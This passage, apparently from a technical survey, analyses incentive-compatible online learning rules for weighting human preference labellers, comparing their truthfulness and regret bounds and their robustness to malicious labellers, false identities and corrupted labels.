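| 0.2 | 0.820 | 0.007% | 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.805 | 0.0001% | 32 |

For small rates, the exaggeration is roughly $\eta\,b(1-b)(2b-1)$. It is largest for beliefs near 0.79, where it is about a tenth of the learning rate. Using more prompts per round also reduces the exaggeration. If the system averages the losses from 20 prompts with independent outcomes, a rate of 1 per round works like a rate of 0.05 on each prompt, and the labeller reports 0.805 instead of 0.899.

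This exaggeration doesn't by itself make Hedge a bad choice. If the best labeller's beliefs match the actual frequencies, exaggerating by $\delta$ raises his loss by only $\delta^2$ per round on average. With five labellers, 10,000 rounds and a rate of 0.2, the exaggeration adds about 4 to the limit of 8, so the system's expected regret against that labeller's beliefs is at most about 12. The proved bound for the linear update in the same case is 269. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the 269 holds for any outcomes. If an adversary chose the outcomes, a labeller who exaggerated by 0.02 in every round could lose several hundred more than his beliefs would have lost. But for labellers whose beliefs are roughly right, a small amount of exaggeration can add less regret than the slow learning that comes with exact truthfulness.

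### Raw weight and weight share

The truthfulness proof for the linear update assumes that a labeller wants raw weight, although his influence depends on his share of the total weight. Freeman and colleagues object to this assumption because doubling every expert's weight would give nobody more influence. Hao and Duan themselves write that relative weight matters in the aggregation, not raw weight.

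If the developer pays in proportion to raw weight, payment fits the assumption better, but such a scheme would be odd because raw weights never rise. For example, with five labellers and 100 planned rounds, the recommended $\alpha$ is 0.12. An honest labeller whose beliefs are always 0.8 and always match the frequencies can then expect his pay to fall to 14% of its starting level by the end.

Under the linear update, a labeller who wants a larger share of the total weight has a reason to misreport. Suppose two labellers have equal weight and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The first believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.8, and his rival reports 0. The rival's weight falls to 0.6 of its value if the outcome is 1 and stays the same if it is 0. Extra weight therefore raises the first labeller's share by about 0.24 per unit when the outcome is 1 and about 0.32 per unit when it is 0. Because weight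 gains him more share when the outcome is 0, he shades his report towards 0 and reports about 0.75 instead of 0.8.

With more labellers, the same person would exaggerate instead. If four rivals report 0, his best report is about 0.82. Freeman and colleagues give a similar example with three or more experts. If one believes 0.5 and all the others report 0, that expert's best report is above 0.5. A labeller therefore has to guess how many others there are and what they will say just to know whether to report too high or too low. The gain from guessing correctly is small. In the two-labeller case, reporting 0.75 raises his expected share from 0.5823 to 0.5826. Freeman and colleagues still consider the effort that experts would spend on such calculations a drawback.

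### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues fixed the problem by borrowing from wagering mechanisms, in which forecasters stake money on their predictions and the operator pays out exactly the total staked. In their mechanism, a forecaster profits when his loss is below the stake-weighted average. They treat each expert's share as his money and have him stake a fraction $\eta$ of it each round. This gives the Weighted-Score Update described earlier, which multiplies each share by $1-\eta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$.

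The average $\bar\ell$ includes the labeller's own loss, so when he reduces his loss slightly, he also reduces the average. If his share is $s$, the net effect is to raise his share by $\eta\,s(1-s)$ times the reduction in his loss. This factor is the same whether the outcome is 1 or 0, and it doesn't depend on what his rivals report. Thus $v_1=v_0$, and he does best by reporting his belief. In the two-labeller example with $\eta=0.4$, reporting his belief gives him an expected share of 0.5640, and reporting 0.75 gives him 0.5638.

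Low regret requires experts to stake only a fraction of their share. If they staked all of it, an expert could lose most of its share on one bad prediction when the others did well, and even the best expert might take a long time to recover.

With $\eta=\sqrt{\ln N/T}$, regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, the same as the linear update's bound after the small tightening described earlier. This holds for any proper loss between 0 and 1 when the system follows one expert chosen at random. It also holds for the weighted average if the loss is convex, as quadratic loss is. Ensuring truthfulness about share therefore does not weaken the regret guarantee. The Weighted-Score Update is the better choice of the two for a developer who expects labellers to care about influence in the next round.

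Freeman and colleagues also cover the case where the developer may not know $T$ in advance. The developer plans for one round, then doubles the planned number of rounds each time it runs out, restarting from equal shares with a smaller $\eta$. The bound rises to about $6.8\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Each restart discards everything learned about the labellers. In the round just before a restart, a myopic labeller's report doesn't affect his next share, so he neither gains nor loses by being honest.

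They leave open whether a truthful rule for share could have a regret bound better than order $\sqrt{T}$ for losses such as the quadratic. Exponential weights achieve constant regret for these losses when the experts are honest.

### Labellers who look ahead

The Weighted-Score Update is truthful for myopic labellers, who care only about the next round. Freeman and colleagues use a two-round example to show that it may not be truthful for forward-looking ones. One expert believes the probability is 0.7 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, while his rival reports 0.4 and then 0. The expert can slightly increase his expected share after both rounds by reporting 0.699 instead of 0.7 in the first.

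He expects to beat his rival in the second round, and his expected gain is proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is his share when that round begins. The gain is greatest when the two shares are equal, so he wants his share to stay close to one half after the first round. He can reduce its swings by moving his report towards his rival's. At the largest step size that Freeman and colleagues allow, 0.5, his best first report is about 0.694. This gains him about four millionths of the total weight, which is too small to matter in practice. Freeman and colleagues do not know whether other cases offer larger gains.

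A more serious problem arises when today's outcome is correlated with a labeller's future accuracy. This affects the linear update even if the labeller cares only about his raw weight. Suppose a driver has just found a camera feed that shows congestion on Route A, and he thinks there is a 60% chance that the feed is reliable. If it is, today's outcome will be 1, and he can be certain and right in every later round. If it isn't, today's outcome will be 0, and he will have to answer 0.5 from then on.

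The driver's weight is worth much more to him if the feed is reliable, because he will keep that weight, whereas he will gradually lose it if the feed is useless. So he would rather have weight when the outcome is 1, and he reports more than 0.6 to get it. In the formula, $v_1$ and $v_0$ are the total weights he can expect in later rounds for each unit of weight he has after this round.

| Planned rounds | Step size α | v₁ | v₀ | Best first report |
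|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.120 | 99 | 32 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 999 | 106 | 0.93 |

The table uses Hao and Duan's recommended step size for five labellers. The distortion grows with the planned number of rounds even though the recommended step size shrinks, whereas exaggeration under Hedge disappears as the learning rate falls. The driver gains only about half a per cent of his expected total weight by misreporting, yet his report moves by 0.22 or 0.33. The simple proof does not account for this distortion because it multiplies expected factors, which is valid only if the rounds are independent.

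This could easily happen in a navigation service, where labellers would see the same roads and use the same sources every week. Each verified outcome would teach them something about how reliable those sources are. The incentive to misreport is strongest early on, when labellers have the most to learn about their sources. Once they know how reliable their sources are, the next outcome teaches them little, and honesty is again close to their best policy.

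### What counts as more weight

Hao and Duan note in a footnote that their mechanisms remain truthful if a labeller's satisfaction is any increasing function of his expected cumulative weight. This guarantee does not cover a labeller who values the weight he actually receives unevenly, for example because the first units matter most to him. Hao and Duan call this extension inherently difficult because his reports would then affect the whole distribution of future weights.

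The distinction can even reverse the comparison with Hedge. If a labeller finds losing half his weight equally bad whether he has a lot or a little, he wants to maximize the expected logarithm of his weight. Hedge lowers that logarithm in proportion to his loss, so he reports honestly. Under the linear update with $\alpha=0.4$ and a belief of 0.8, his best report for the next round is about 0.76.

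Prizes cause stronger distortions. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, forecasters predict one event with a true probability of 0.5, and the one with the lowest quadratic loss wins. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can never win, even though she is exactly right. She can raise her chance of winning to one half by reporting 0 or 1. The winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle admitted to skewing his predictions. A developer who gives a bonus to the labeller with the highest weight, or publishes a leaderboard that labellers care about, may create the same incentive even if the rule for updating weights gives labellers no reason to misreport.

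### Nearly honest reports

Frongillo and colleagues accept that labellers will misreport a little and prove that the misreports are too small to matter much. They study the exponential rule, which they call Multiplicative Weights. Each forecaster in their model wants a larger share of the weight, or equivalently a higher chance of being selected by the system. Forecasters may care about any mix of future rounds, as long as they care about at least one.

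Approximate truthfulness is commonly defined to mean that nobody gains much by lying. Frongillo and colleagues use a stricter definition: a mechanism is $\gamma$-approximately truthful if every report more than $\gamma$ from the forecaster's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report is better for him whatever his rivals do. The stricter definition is needed because a forecaster may tell a large lie for a small gain. The driver with the camera feed, for example, moved his report by a third of the scale and gained very little.

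The proof starts from the formula for the best report. Changing one outcome from 0 to 1 changes each forecaster's total score by at most 1. The proof uses this to show that $v_1$ and $v_0$ differ by a factor of at most $e^{3\eta}$. When $\eta$ is below one quarter, the best report is therefore within $4\eta$ of the belief. This bound holds whatever happens in the other rounds, so it also holds when the forecaster averages over his beliefs about them.

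A regret bound follows from adding up two costs. Against the reports, regret is at most $2\eta T+\ln N/\eta$. Reports that are wrong by up to $4\eta$ can change each round's quadratic loss by at most $8\eta$, which adds $8\eta T$. Choosing the best $\eta$ gives

$$R(T)\le 2\sqrt{10\,T\ln N}.$$

This bound is still of order $\sqrt{T}$, and it is measured against the labellers' beliefs even though they may lie. Its constant is about three times that of Hao and Duan's bound, but it covers a much more plausible labeller, who wants influence and looks ahead. With five labellers, the bound is better than always answering 0.5 only after about 1,030 rounds, compared with 116 for Hao and Duan's. At one round per week, 1,030 rounds take nearly twenty years.

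The result assumes that forecasters regard events as independent, do not revise their beliefs as the game goes on, and treat their rivals' future reports as beyond their influence. The independence assumption excludes the driver with the camera feed. Frongillo and colleagues also worry that forecasters may waste effort studying their competitors. A smaller $\eta$ would make that less worthwhile but would slow the system's learning.

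### Exactly honest reports

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) introduced FPL-ELF, a mechanism that achieves exact truthfulness with vanishing regret by replacing weights with lotteries.

1. For every past round, it draws one labeller at random as the candidate.
2. It gives that candidate a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is his loss in that round.
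3. It adds up the points from all past rounds and follows the labeller with the fewest, using a small random number to break ties.

The system redraws all the lotteries before the next round. A labeller's share is now his probability of having the fewest points. To compute a weighted average, the developer could estimate these probabilities by running the lotteries many times.

A labeller's report in a given round affects only his own chance of a penalty point for that round. An extra point can only hurt him, whatever points are given in other rounds, so he wants to minimize his expected loss. With a strictly proper loss, that means reporting his belief. This argument holds for every future round at once, so it doesn't matter which of them he cares about.

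Using only one candidate per round keeps the incentives exact, because no other labeller can receive a penalty point in the round in which the candidate is at risk. The system would learn faster if every labeller drew his own penalty point in every round, but his rivals' points would then depend on the same outcome as his own. Avoiding a point might be worth more to him when the outcome was 1 than when it was 0, and he would shade his report again.

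The drawback is that the system uses only one labeller's accuracy from each round, even though all of them reported. Regret is of order $\sqrt{TN}\,\log T$, whereas rules that are not exactly truthful can achieve $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Ignoring constants and the extra logarithm, the regret is still more than three times as large for 40 labellers and nearly five times as large for 100. Komiyama and colleagues think the $\log T$ comes from their method of proof. They suspect $\sqrt{TN}$ is unavoidable for any exactly truthful mechanism with forward-looking experts, but they have not proved it.

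Unlike Frongillo and colleagues' model, their theorem allows a labeller to have views about his rivals, such as that they will probably report high numbers when the outcome is 1. But he must still regard each round as independent of the others, so the driver with the camera feed can defeat this mechanism too. Approximate truthfulness looks better for most developers, because labellers are unlikely to calculate gains of a fraction of a per cent, and exact truthfulness makes the system slower at finding the best labellers, especially when there are many.

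| Mechanism | What the labeller wants | Truthfulness | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear update | Sum of raw weights | Exact, if rounds are independent | √(T ln N) |
| Weighted-Score Update | Share in the next round | Exact | √(T ln N) |
| Exponential weights | Share in any future rounds | Within 4η, if rounds are independent | √(T ln N) |
| FPL-ELF | Share in any future rounds | Exact, if rounds are independent | √(TN) log T |

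### When the developer cares about a different loss

All of these results use a proper loss both to set the weights and to measure the system's error. Roughgarden and Schrijvers showed that if the developer instead measures error by absolute loss, no algorithm has vanishing regret with selfish experts, even if it is randomized or not truthful. Ordinary algorithms do achieve vanishing regret under the same loss when the experts are honest.

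If the developer sets weights by absolute loss, with the linear formula, a labeller reports 1 whenever his belief is above 0.5. Suppose a labeller's belief is 0.99 in every round where the outcome is 1, and 0.51 in every round where it is 0. If the two outcomes are equally common, his beliefs have an average absolute loss of 0.26. But he reports 1 every time, so his reports contain no information. If the outcomes otherwise look like coin tosses, a system that relies on him loses 0.5 per round on average, and its regret grows by 0.24 per round.

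Alternatively, the developer can set weights by quadratic loss, which elicits honest reports but may favour the wrong labeller. Suppose one labeller always believes 0.5, and another is always certain and is wrong in 30% of rounds. The cautious labeller has the lower average quadratic loss, 0.25 against 0.30, but a much higher absolute loss, 0.5 against 0.3. The system shifts influence to him and eventually loses 0.2 more per round in absolute loss than the best labeller. The theorem rules out any compromise that would make the average regret vanish.

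Quadratic loss avoids the dilemma because it makes labellers honest and is also the measure by which the developer judges them. Whether it is the right measure depends on how the developer uses the combined report. Suppose the weighted average is 0.85 and he picks the preferred response at random, choosing the first with that probability. If the first response is in fact better, he trains on a false label 15% of the time. The absolute loss is also 0.15, while the quadratic loss is 0.0225. Absolute loss is therefore the right measure for a developer who draws labels this way and wants few false ones. A regret bound for quadratic loss does not limit how many more false labels he gets than he would have got using the best labeller's beliefs.

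## Learning whom to trust when only one labeller is asked at a time

Hao and Duan's linear update requires a report from every labeller on every prompt. If OpenAI had trained InstructGPT this way, each of its 40 contractors would have judged all 33,000 or so prompts, for about 1.3 million reports in total. Hao and Duan therefore also study the opposite extreme, limited feedback, where the system asks one labeller per round. They note that each extra query takes time and money, and that labellers who are phone users face battery and network limits.

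Sometimes only one informed report is available. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) describes a forecasting agency that pays one forecaster a fixed fee to research an event. The others do no research, so they have no informed belief to report.

Under limited feedback, the system uses the chosen labeller's report alone as the training label, so an extreme answer is not averaged with others. The system also learns only that labeller's loss. Computer scientists call this bandit feedback, by analogy with a gambler who learns a slot machine's payout only by playing it.

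The system must keep asking labellers who have done badly so far. Suppose one labeller has a loss of 0.1 per round on average, and another always answers 0.5 and so always has a loss of 0.25. The system asks each of them once, and the better labeller happens to have a loss of 0.6. If the system then always asks whoever has the lower average loss so far, it never asks the better labeller again, and its regret grows by about 0.15 per round.

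### Importance weighting

Adding up the observed losses would be misleading, because labellers who are asked more often accumulate more loss. Suppose the system asks labeller A in 80 of 100 rounds and labeller B in the other 20. A loses 0.1 each time and B loses 0.3. Their observed totals are 8 and 6, so A looks worse despite losing less per round.

Importance weighting corrects this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of having observed it. If the system asks labeller $i$ with probability $q_i$, its estimate of his loss is

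$$\hat\ell_i=\begin{cases}\ell_i/q_i & \text{if it asks him,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each of A's reports now counts as 0.125 and each of B's as 1.5. The totals are 10 and 30, the same as if both had reported in every round. However, a single estimate can be very large. If the system asked B in only 1% of rounds, one of B's reports would count as a loss of 30, although no real loss exceeds 1.

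EXP3, the standard algorithm for bandit feedback, uses these estimates in exponential weights. It multiplies the chosen labeller's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell/q}$, so his effective learning rate is $\eta/q$ rather than $\eta$, and a higher rate leads him to exaggerate more. With $\eta=0.05$, a labeller who believes 0.8 does best to report 0.805 under full feedback. If the system chooses among 20 labellers with equal probability, his effective rate is 1 and his best report is 0.899. Hao and Duan use an example of this kind, in which only the first report matters, to prove that EXP3 is not truthful.

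The labeller misreports because the exponential factor is not linear in his loss. Dividing by $q$ magnifies the problem but does not cause it, because the system fixes $q$ before he reports and the division only rescales his loss. The size of the misreport also depends on the learning rate and the minimum selection probability. With the values that Hao and Duan use for EXP3 in their simulations, the effective rate never exceeds one half, and a labeller whose belief is 0.8 reports at most 0.85.

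### A truthful rule that learns slowly

Freeman and colleagues kept importance weighting and replaced the exponential factor with their Weighted-Score Update. In each round, their algorithm WSU-UX does the following.

1. It asks labeller $i$ with probability $q_i=(1-\varepsilon)s_i+\varepsilon/N$, where $s_i$ is his weight share and $\varepsilon$ is the exploration rate.
2. It divides his loss by $q_i$ and sets everyone else's estimated loss to zero.
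3. It applies the Weighted-Score Update to these estimates.

The exploration rate keeps every $q_i$ above $\varepsilon/N$. Without this minimum, one very large estimate could push a labeller's share below zero. A labeller cannot influence the random part of the selection, and the rest of the selection is linear in his loss, so a myopic labeller reports his belief.

With the recommended settings for 5 labellers and 1,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.13, so the system ignores past accuracy in roughly one round in eight. Freeman and colleagues prove that

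$$R(T)\le 2\,(4T)^{2/3}(N\ln N)^{1/3}.$$

Mortazavi and colleagues showed that the $T^{2/3}$ regret bound for WSU-UX has the right order in $T$. Whatever step size and exploration rate the developer chooses, for a long enough game there is a sequence of losses on which the regret is at least of order $T^{2/3}$. The bound might have been loose, since EXP3 achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ when labellers are honest, and WSU-UX did almost as well as EXP3 in tests on football forecasts. In the hardest case, they choose losses that make the estimates of the best labeller's loss fluctuate widely for a constant fraction of the rounds but still leave him ahead of the others at the end.

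When the weight update uses a linear factor, fluctuating loss estimates penalise a labeller merely because the system seldom asks him. Suppose two labellers incur a loss of 0.5 on every report, and the system asks the first in 90 rounds out of 100 and the second in 10. With $\eta=0.05$, each report multiplies the first labeller's weight by 0.972 and the second's by 0.75. After 100 rounds the first has 0.079 of his initial weight left and the second 0.056, although they are equally accurate. An exponential factor would leave both with 0.082. If the seldom-asked labeller is the best, he falls further behind than his errors justify. WSU-UX can reduce this effect only by exploring more or learning more slowly, and both add regret.

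### Recovering the faster rate

*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) gives three ways to achieve $\sqrt{T}$ regret with truthful updates. The simplest changes one line of WSU-UX. The system multiplies each loss by $1-\eta/q$ before dividing it by $q$, which reduces the loss more for labellers it asks less often. In the last example, the second labeller would then keep 0.263 of his weight and the first 0.091.

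The discount overshoots in this example. An exact correction would involve the square of the loss, and the update would no longer be linear or truthful. Zimmert and Marinov prove that the rate is still $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ despite the overshooting.

The discount factor must stay positive, or a labeller would gain by being wrong. The theorem as printed sets $\varepsilon=\eta N/2$, which allows $q$ to fall to $\eta/2$ and the factor to reach −1. A lemma in the same paper requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least $2\eta N$. Setting $\varepsilon=2\eta N$ in the theorem keeps the factor positive and changes only the constant in the bound.

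Their second algorithm, LB-Prod, does not use importance weighting. When the chosen labeller has share $s$ and loss $\ell$, the system takes $\eta\ell s$ from his share and divides it among all labellers, including him, in proportion to the squares of their shares. Suppose five labellers each have a share of 0.2 and $\eta$ is 0.1. If the system asks one of them and his loss is 0.5, it takes 0.01 from his share and each of the five receives 0.002. He ends with 0.192 and the others with 0.202 each.

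LB-Prod needs no division because two effects cancel. A labeller's average wait between turns, in rounds, is one divided by his share. A given loss adds more rounds to a long wait than to a short one, but a labeller with a long wait also reports less often. In each round, every labeller's wait therefore grows on average by about $\eta$ times the difference between his loss and a benchmark common to all labellers, however often the system asks him.

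The chosen labeller's new share falls in proportion to his loss, at the same rate whichever outcome occurs. If he cares about his chance of being chosen in the next round, he does best by reporting his belief. With $\eta=\sqrt{N\ln T/2T}$, regret is at most

$$2+\frac{N\ln T}{\eta}+\frac{2\eta T}{1-\eta},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{TN\ln T}$. The table compares the two rates, and then the proved bounds for five labellers. The last column is the most regret that a system could have if it always answered 0.5.

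| Rounds | T^(2/3) | √T | WSU-UX bound | LB-Prod bound | Always answering 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 1,010 | 567 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 2,154 | 316 | 21,758 | 6,847 | 25,000 |

The slower rate is about three times as large as the faster one after 1,000 rounds and seven times as large after 100,000. Halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds at the slower rate and four times as many at the faster one. The bound for WSU-UX improves on answering 0.5 only after about 66,000 rounds, and the bound for LB-Prod does so after about 6,000.

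A developer can reach that many rounds if each comparison counts as one round. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would be enough for LB-Prod with five labellers. But the system would need each verified outcome before choosing the next labeller, so if outcomes arrive once a week, 6,000 rounds would take more than a century.

By these bounds, asking one labeller at a time uses reports about as efficiently as asking all $N$. Suppose the developer can collect $B$ reports. Under full feedback they last for $B/N$ rounds, and the average regret is of order $\sqrt{N\ln N/B}$. Under limited feedback they last for $B$ rounds, and the corrected WSU-UX has average regret of the same order. The reports also cover $N$ times as many prompts, but each prompt needs a verified outcome, so limited feedback brings a saving only if those outcomes are cheap.

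These are all worst-case rates. Zimmert and Marinov's third algorithm, TS-Prod, has worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{TN}$, but its regret grows only logarithmically in $T$ when each labeller's losses come from a fixed distribution and one labeller is clearly best. Its updates are linear too, so it remains truthful for myopic labellers. Of these algorithms, it seems best suited to ordinary labellers whose accuracy is stable.

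### Hao and Duan's mixed selection mechanism

Hao and Duan select a labeller with probability equal to his weight share, $q_i=w_i/\sum_j w_j$. The system also keeps a separate score $g_i$ for each labeller, which starts at 1. After the chosen labeller reports, it updates his score and then his weight:

$$g_i\leftarrow g_i\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{\ell_i}{q_i}\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{q_i}\right)\right),\qquad w_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,g_i+\beta .$$

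Everyone else's score and weight stay the same. The step size $\alpha$ sets how strongly a loss reduces the score. The parameter $\beta$ guarantees a minimum weight, so that even a labeller with a terrible record gets an occasional turn. The factor $1-\alpha/q_i$ is the same discount that Zimmert and Marinov had added to WSU-UX. The recommended values are

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{7NT}},\qquad \beta=2\sqrt{\frac{N\ln N}{7T}} .$$

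With these values, $\beta/N$ equals $2\alpha$. Every labeller's selection probability is at least $\beta/N$, so the discount factor lies between one half and 1. For 5 labellers and 1,000 rounds, $\alpha$ is about 0.007, $\beta$ is about 0.07, and even the worst labeller has at least a 1.4% chance of being asked.

Hao and Duan claim regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the same as under full feedback. The rate is credible, given Zimmert and Marinov's result for a very similar update, but the bound grows much faster with the number of labellers, $N$, than it does under full feedback. One term of the bound, $\ln N/\alpha$, equals $\sqrt{7TN\ln N}$. With 40 labellers, this term alone exceeds the regret of always answering 0.5 for about the first 16,500 rounds.

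### Whether honesty still pays in later rounds

Hao and Duan say that their mechanism is truthful for labellers who want to maximise the sum of their weights over all rounds. As with the linear update, they prove this only for the next round and assert it for later ones. Here the assertion needs an argument, because a labeller's report changes his weight, which changes how often the system asks him again.

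The assertion would be correct if the mechanism had no discount factor and the labeller regarded the rounds as independent. A labeller with half the chance of selection would report half as often but lose twice as large a fraction of his score each time, so his expected score would fall by the fraction $\alpha\ell$ per round whatever his weight. With the discount, it falls by $\alpha\ell-\alpha^2\ell/q$, which is slightly less when $q$ is small. Losing weight therefore slightly reduces the fraction he can expect to lose in later rounds, by an amount that depends on how much weight he has left.

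As a result, a labeller's best strategy is not always to report his exact belief. In an example with two labellers, three rounds and the recommended parameters, the system asks the first labeller in round one, when his belief is 0.8 and he expects it to be 0.5 in round two. His best first report is 0.79998. No real labeller would bother with such a small lie, so the gap in the proof matters little in this case.

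The assumed goal causes more trouble. Under this mechanism, a labeller's weight can fall only when he reports. If he wants weight for its own sake, he would rather never be asked, and he would decline every request if he could do so without penalty. Hao and Duan do not allow for refusals. A labeller who earns a fee per report would more naturally want to be chosen often, like the forecasters in Mortazavi and colleagues' example.

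Such a labeller shades his reports towards 0.5. Extra weight raises his chance of selection more when his weight is low, so he cares more about accuracy if the outcome goes against his report. With five equally weighted labellers and 1,000 planned rounds, a labeller who believes the probability is 0.8 and considers only the next round reports 0.799. He does not need to guess what the others will report, because when the system asks him, it asks no one else.

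None of the other limited-feedback algorithms is known to be truthful for forward-looking labellers. Freeman and colleagues give examples in which WSU-UX rewards such labellers for misreporting, though only negligibly. Zimmert and Marinov leave open whether any algorithm of this kind can be truthful for them.

The distortion is much larger when a labeller can learn from today's outcome how accurate he will be later. The driver with the new camera feed believed 0.6 and would have reported 0.93 under full feedback with 1,000 planned rounds. Under Hao and Duan's limited-feedback mechanism, he would report about 0.75 if he wanted weight. He exaggerates less because $\alpha$ is less than a fifth as large, so he would lose weight more slowly if the feed were useless.

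## Guarantees against malicious labellers

A malicious labeller will give up weight if his false reports damage the model, so none of the truthfulness results constrains him. The regret bound is more useful, because Hao and Duan need honesty only to replace reports with beliefs. For any reports at all, their algebra gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\bar p^{\,t}-o^t\right)^2\;\le\;\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_i^t-o^t\right)^2+3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} .$$

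The malicious labellers may know the outcomes in advance, watch everyone's weights, coordinate with each other, or report honestly for years before they start lying. If one labeller always reports his true beliefs, the system's total loss exceeds his by at most the last term. The developer doesn't need to know who he is, and honest labellers don't need to be a majority.

The bound is useful only if the honest labeller is also accurate, because doing about as well as someone who always believes 0.5 is no better than ignoring everyone. If the only well-informed labeller is malicious, the bound gives little protection.

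Suppose there are five labellers and 1,000 planned rounds. One is always certain and right, and the other four are always certain and wrong. At first, the average report is off by 0.8. The liars lose about 4% of their weight in every round while the honest labeller keeps all of his, and after 36 rounds he has more than half of the total. Over all 1,000 rounds, the system's regret is about 21, compared with 640 under equal weights.

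This is the same regret as when the other four always answer 0.5. Liars who are always certain do four times as much damage with the same share of the weight, but they also lose weight about four times as fast.

The theorem limits only the total regret. In this example the bound is 85, which would allow 85 consecutive rounds of complete failure if the system matched the best labeller in all the others. Reweighting also doesn't correct labels that the model has already learned from. A developer who discovers the liars late would have to recompute the old labels with the new weights and retrain the model.

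### False identities

One person may control many accounts. Under full feedback, the bound depends on the number of accounts only through $\ln N$, so going from 5 accounts to 500 roughly doubles the bound. The table extends the example to more liars. Each row assumes 1,000 rounds and one honest labeller who makes no mistakes.

| Accounts | Rounds in which liars hold most of the weight | Regret | Proved bound | Regret of equal weights |
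|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 21 | 85 | 640 |
| 50 | 65 | 49 | 133 | 960 |
| 500 | 81 | 68 | 167 | 996 |

Regret in this example triples rather than doubles, but it stays well below the bound. The bound also takes longer to become useful. With 500 accounts, the bound improves on always answering 0.5 only after 448 rounds, compared with 116 rounds for 5 accounts.

Since malicious labellers ignore incentives, a truthful update has no advantage against them. Exponential weights do much better. With a learning rate of one half, their constant bound of $2\ln N$ also holds for any reports, giving 3.2 for 5 accounts and 12.4 for 500. The 499 liars in the last row would hold most of the weight for 13 rounds instead of 81. At that learning rate, a strategic labeller who believes 0.8 reports about 0.85 under full feedback. A developer who worries more about malice than about small exaggerations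 should probably accept this distortion.

The $\ln N$ term comes from giving every account the same starting weight. More generally, it is the logarithm of the total starting weight divided by the honest labeller's starting weight. Suppose the developer gives each of five vetted labellers a weight of 1, then divides one more unit among 495 unvetted accounts. For an honest labeller among the five, the term is $\ln 6$ rather than $\ln 500$, and with the step size set accordingly, the bound is less than 6% higher than it would be without the extra accounts. However, a good labeller among the 495 takes longer to gain influence.

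The proof also assumes that every account exists from the start. A late account with weight 1 can take a large share of the total weight, as in the earlier example of a labeller who returned under a new name. The developer can solve this problem by giving each newcomer a starting weight equal to the current total weight divided by the number of accounts opened so far. The newcomer's only effect on the bound is then to raise $N$ by one. The same is true if someone repeatedly abandons a discredited account and opens another, as long as the developer counts every account ever opened.

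False identities do much more harm when the system asks one labeller at a time, because it has to keep trying every account. The main term in Hao and Duan's bound for this limited-feedback setting grows with $\sqrt{N\ln N}$, which is about twenty times as large for 500 accounts as for 5. With 500 accounts and fewer than 1,776 rounds, their recommended minimum weight $\beta$ would be above 1, which is impossible. A developer who opens such a system to the public would need to limit who can join.

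### Misreports on a small share of prompts

Hao and Duan's update depends only on a labeller's average loss over the round. A labeller who is certain but wrong on 2% of the prompts and perfect on the rest has an average loss of 0.02. A well-calibrated colleague who is 90% sure of every answer has an expected loss of 0.09. With five labellers and 100 planned rounds, the first finishes with 79% of his starting weight and the second with about 34%. By the measure that sets the weights, the first is the better labeller. His weight is the same whether he is malicious or just ignorant of one subject.

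The combined labels have the same problem. If they are off by 0.1 on 98% of prompts and completely wrong on the other 2%, their average squared loss is about 0.03. Labels that are off by 0.2 on every prompt have a higher average loss, 0.04, although they never indicate the wrong preference.

A subject that makes up a share $f$ of the prompts can add at most $fT$ to the total loss over $T$ rounds. So even if the best labeller is perfect, the regret bound rules out complete failure on that subject only once the bound is smaller than $fT$. With five labellers and Hao and Duan's bound, this takes about 725 rounds for a subject with 10% of the prompts and about 72,000 for one with 1%. Exponential weights need only 33 and 322 rounds respectively, provided the best labeller reports honestly.

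One remedy is to keep separate weights for each subject. Each subject then has its own regret bound, which is as small as the original because the bound doesn't depend on the number of prompts in a round. This works only if every round includes a verified prompt on every subject. A subject that comes up in one round out of ten gets 100 updates in 1,000 rounds, fewer than the 116 that Hao and Duan's bound needs with five labellers. The developer must also choose the subjects in advance. If the misreports fall on a small part of one subject, the system again averages them with accurate reports.

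### Corruption budgets

For many questions, the developer never learns a verified outcome and so cannot judge labellers by their past accuracy. An alternative is to assume that few labels are false. Regret bounds proved under this assumption depend on a corruption budget $C$, the maximum number of labels the adversary can alter.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies malicious labellers in a dueling bandit, where the system picks two options and is told only which one won. One round works as follows.

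1. The system sees a prompt and chooses two responses.
2. The true label depends on the two responses' scores, for example through the Bradley–Terry formula. The score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the system has to learn the weights of the features.
3. The adversary sees both responses and the true label, and decides whether to flip it. He may do so at most $C$ times in $T$ rounds.
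4. The system receives the label, without knowing whether it is genuine, and updates its estimate of the scores.

Regret here is measured against the best available response rather than the best labeller. It adds up how far the scores of the two chosen responses fall below the score of that best response. Labellers' identities don't matter, so five hundred accounts that each submit one false label use up the same budget as one account that submits five hundred. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) makes a similar link for systems that learn rankings from clicks, where earlier work modelled fake users as a bounded number of corrupted rounds.

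The defence is to reduce the weight of certain comparisons rather than certain people. A false label does the most damage when the system has little other evidence about the features in which the two responses differ. Di and colleagues measure this uncertainty by a number $u$ and give the comparison a weight of

$$\min\left\{1,\frac{\tau}{u}\right\},\qquad \tau=\frac{1}{C}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\kappa}} .$$

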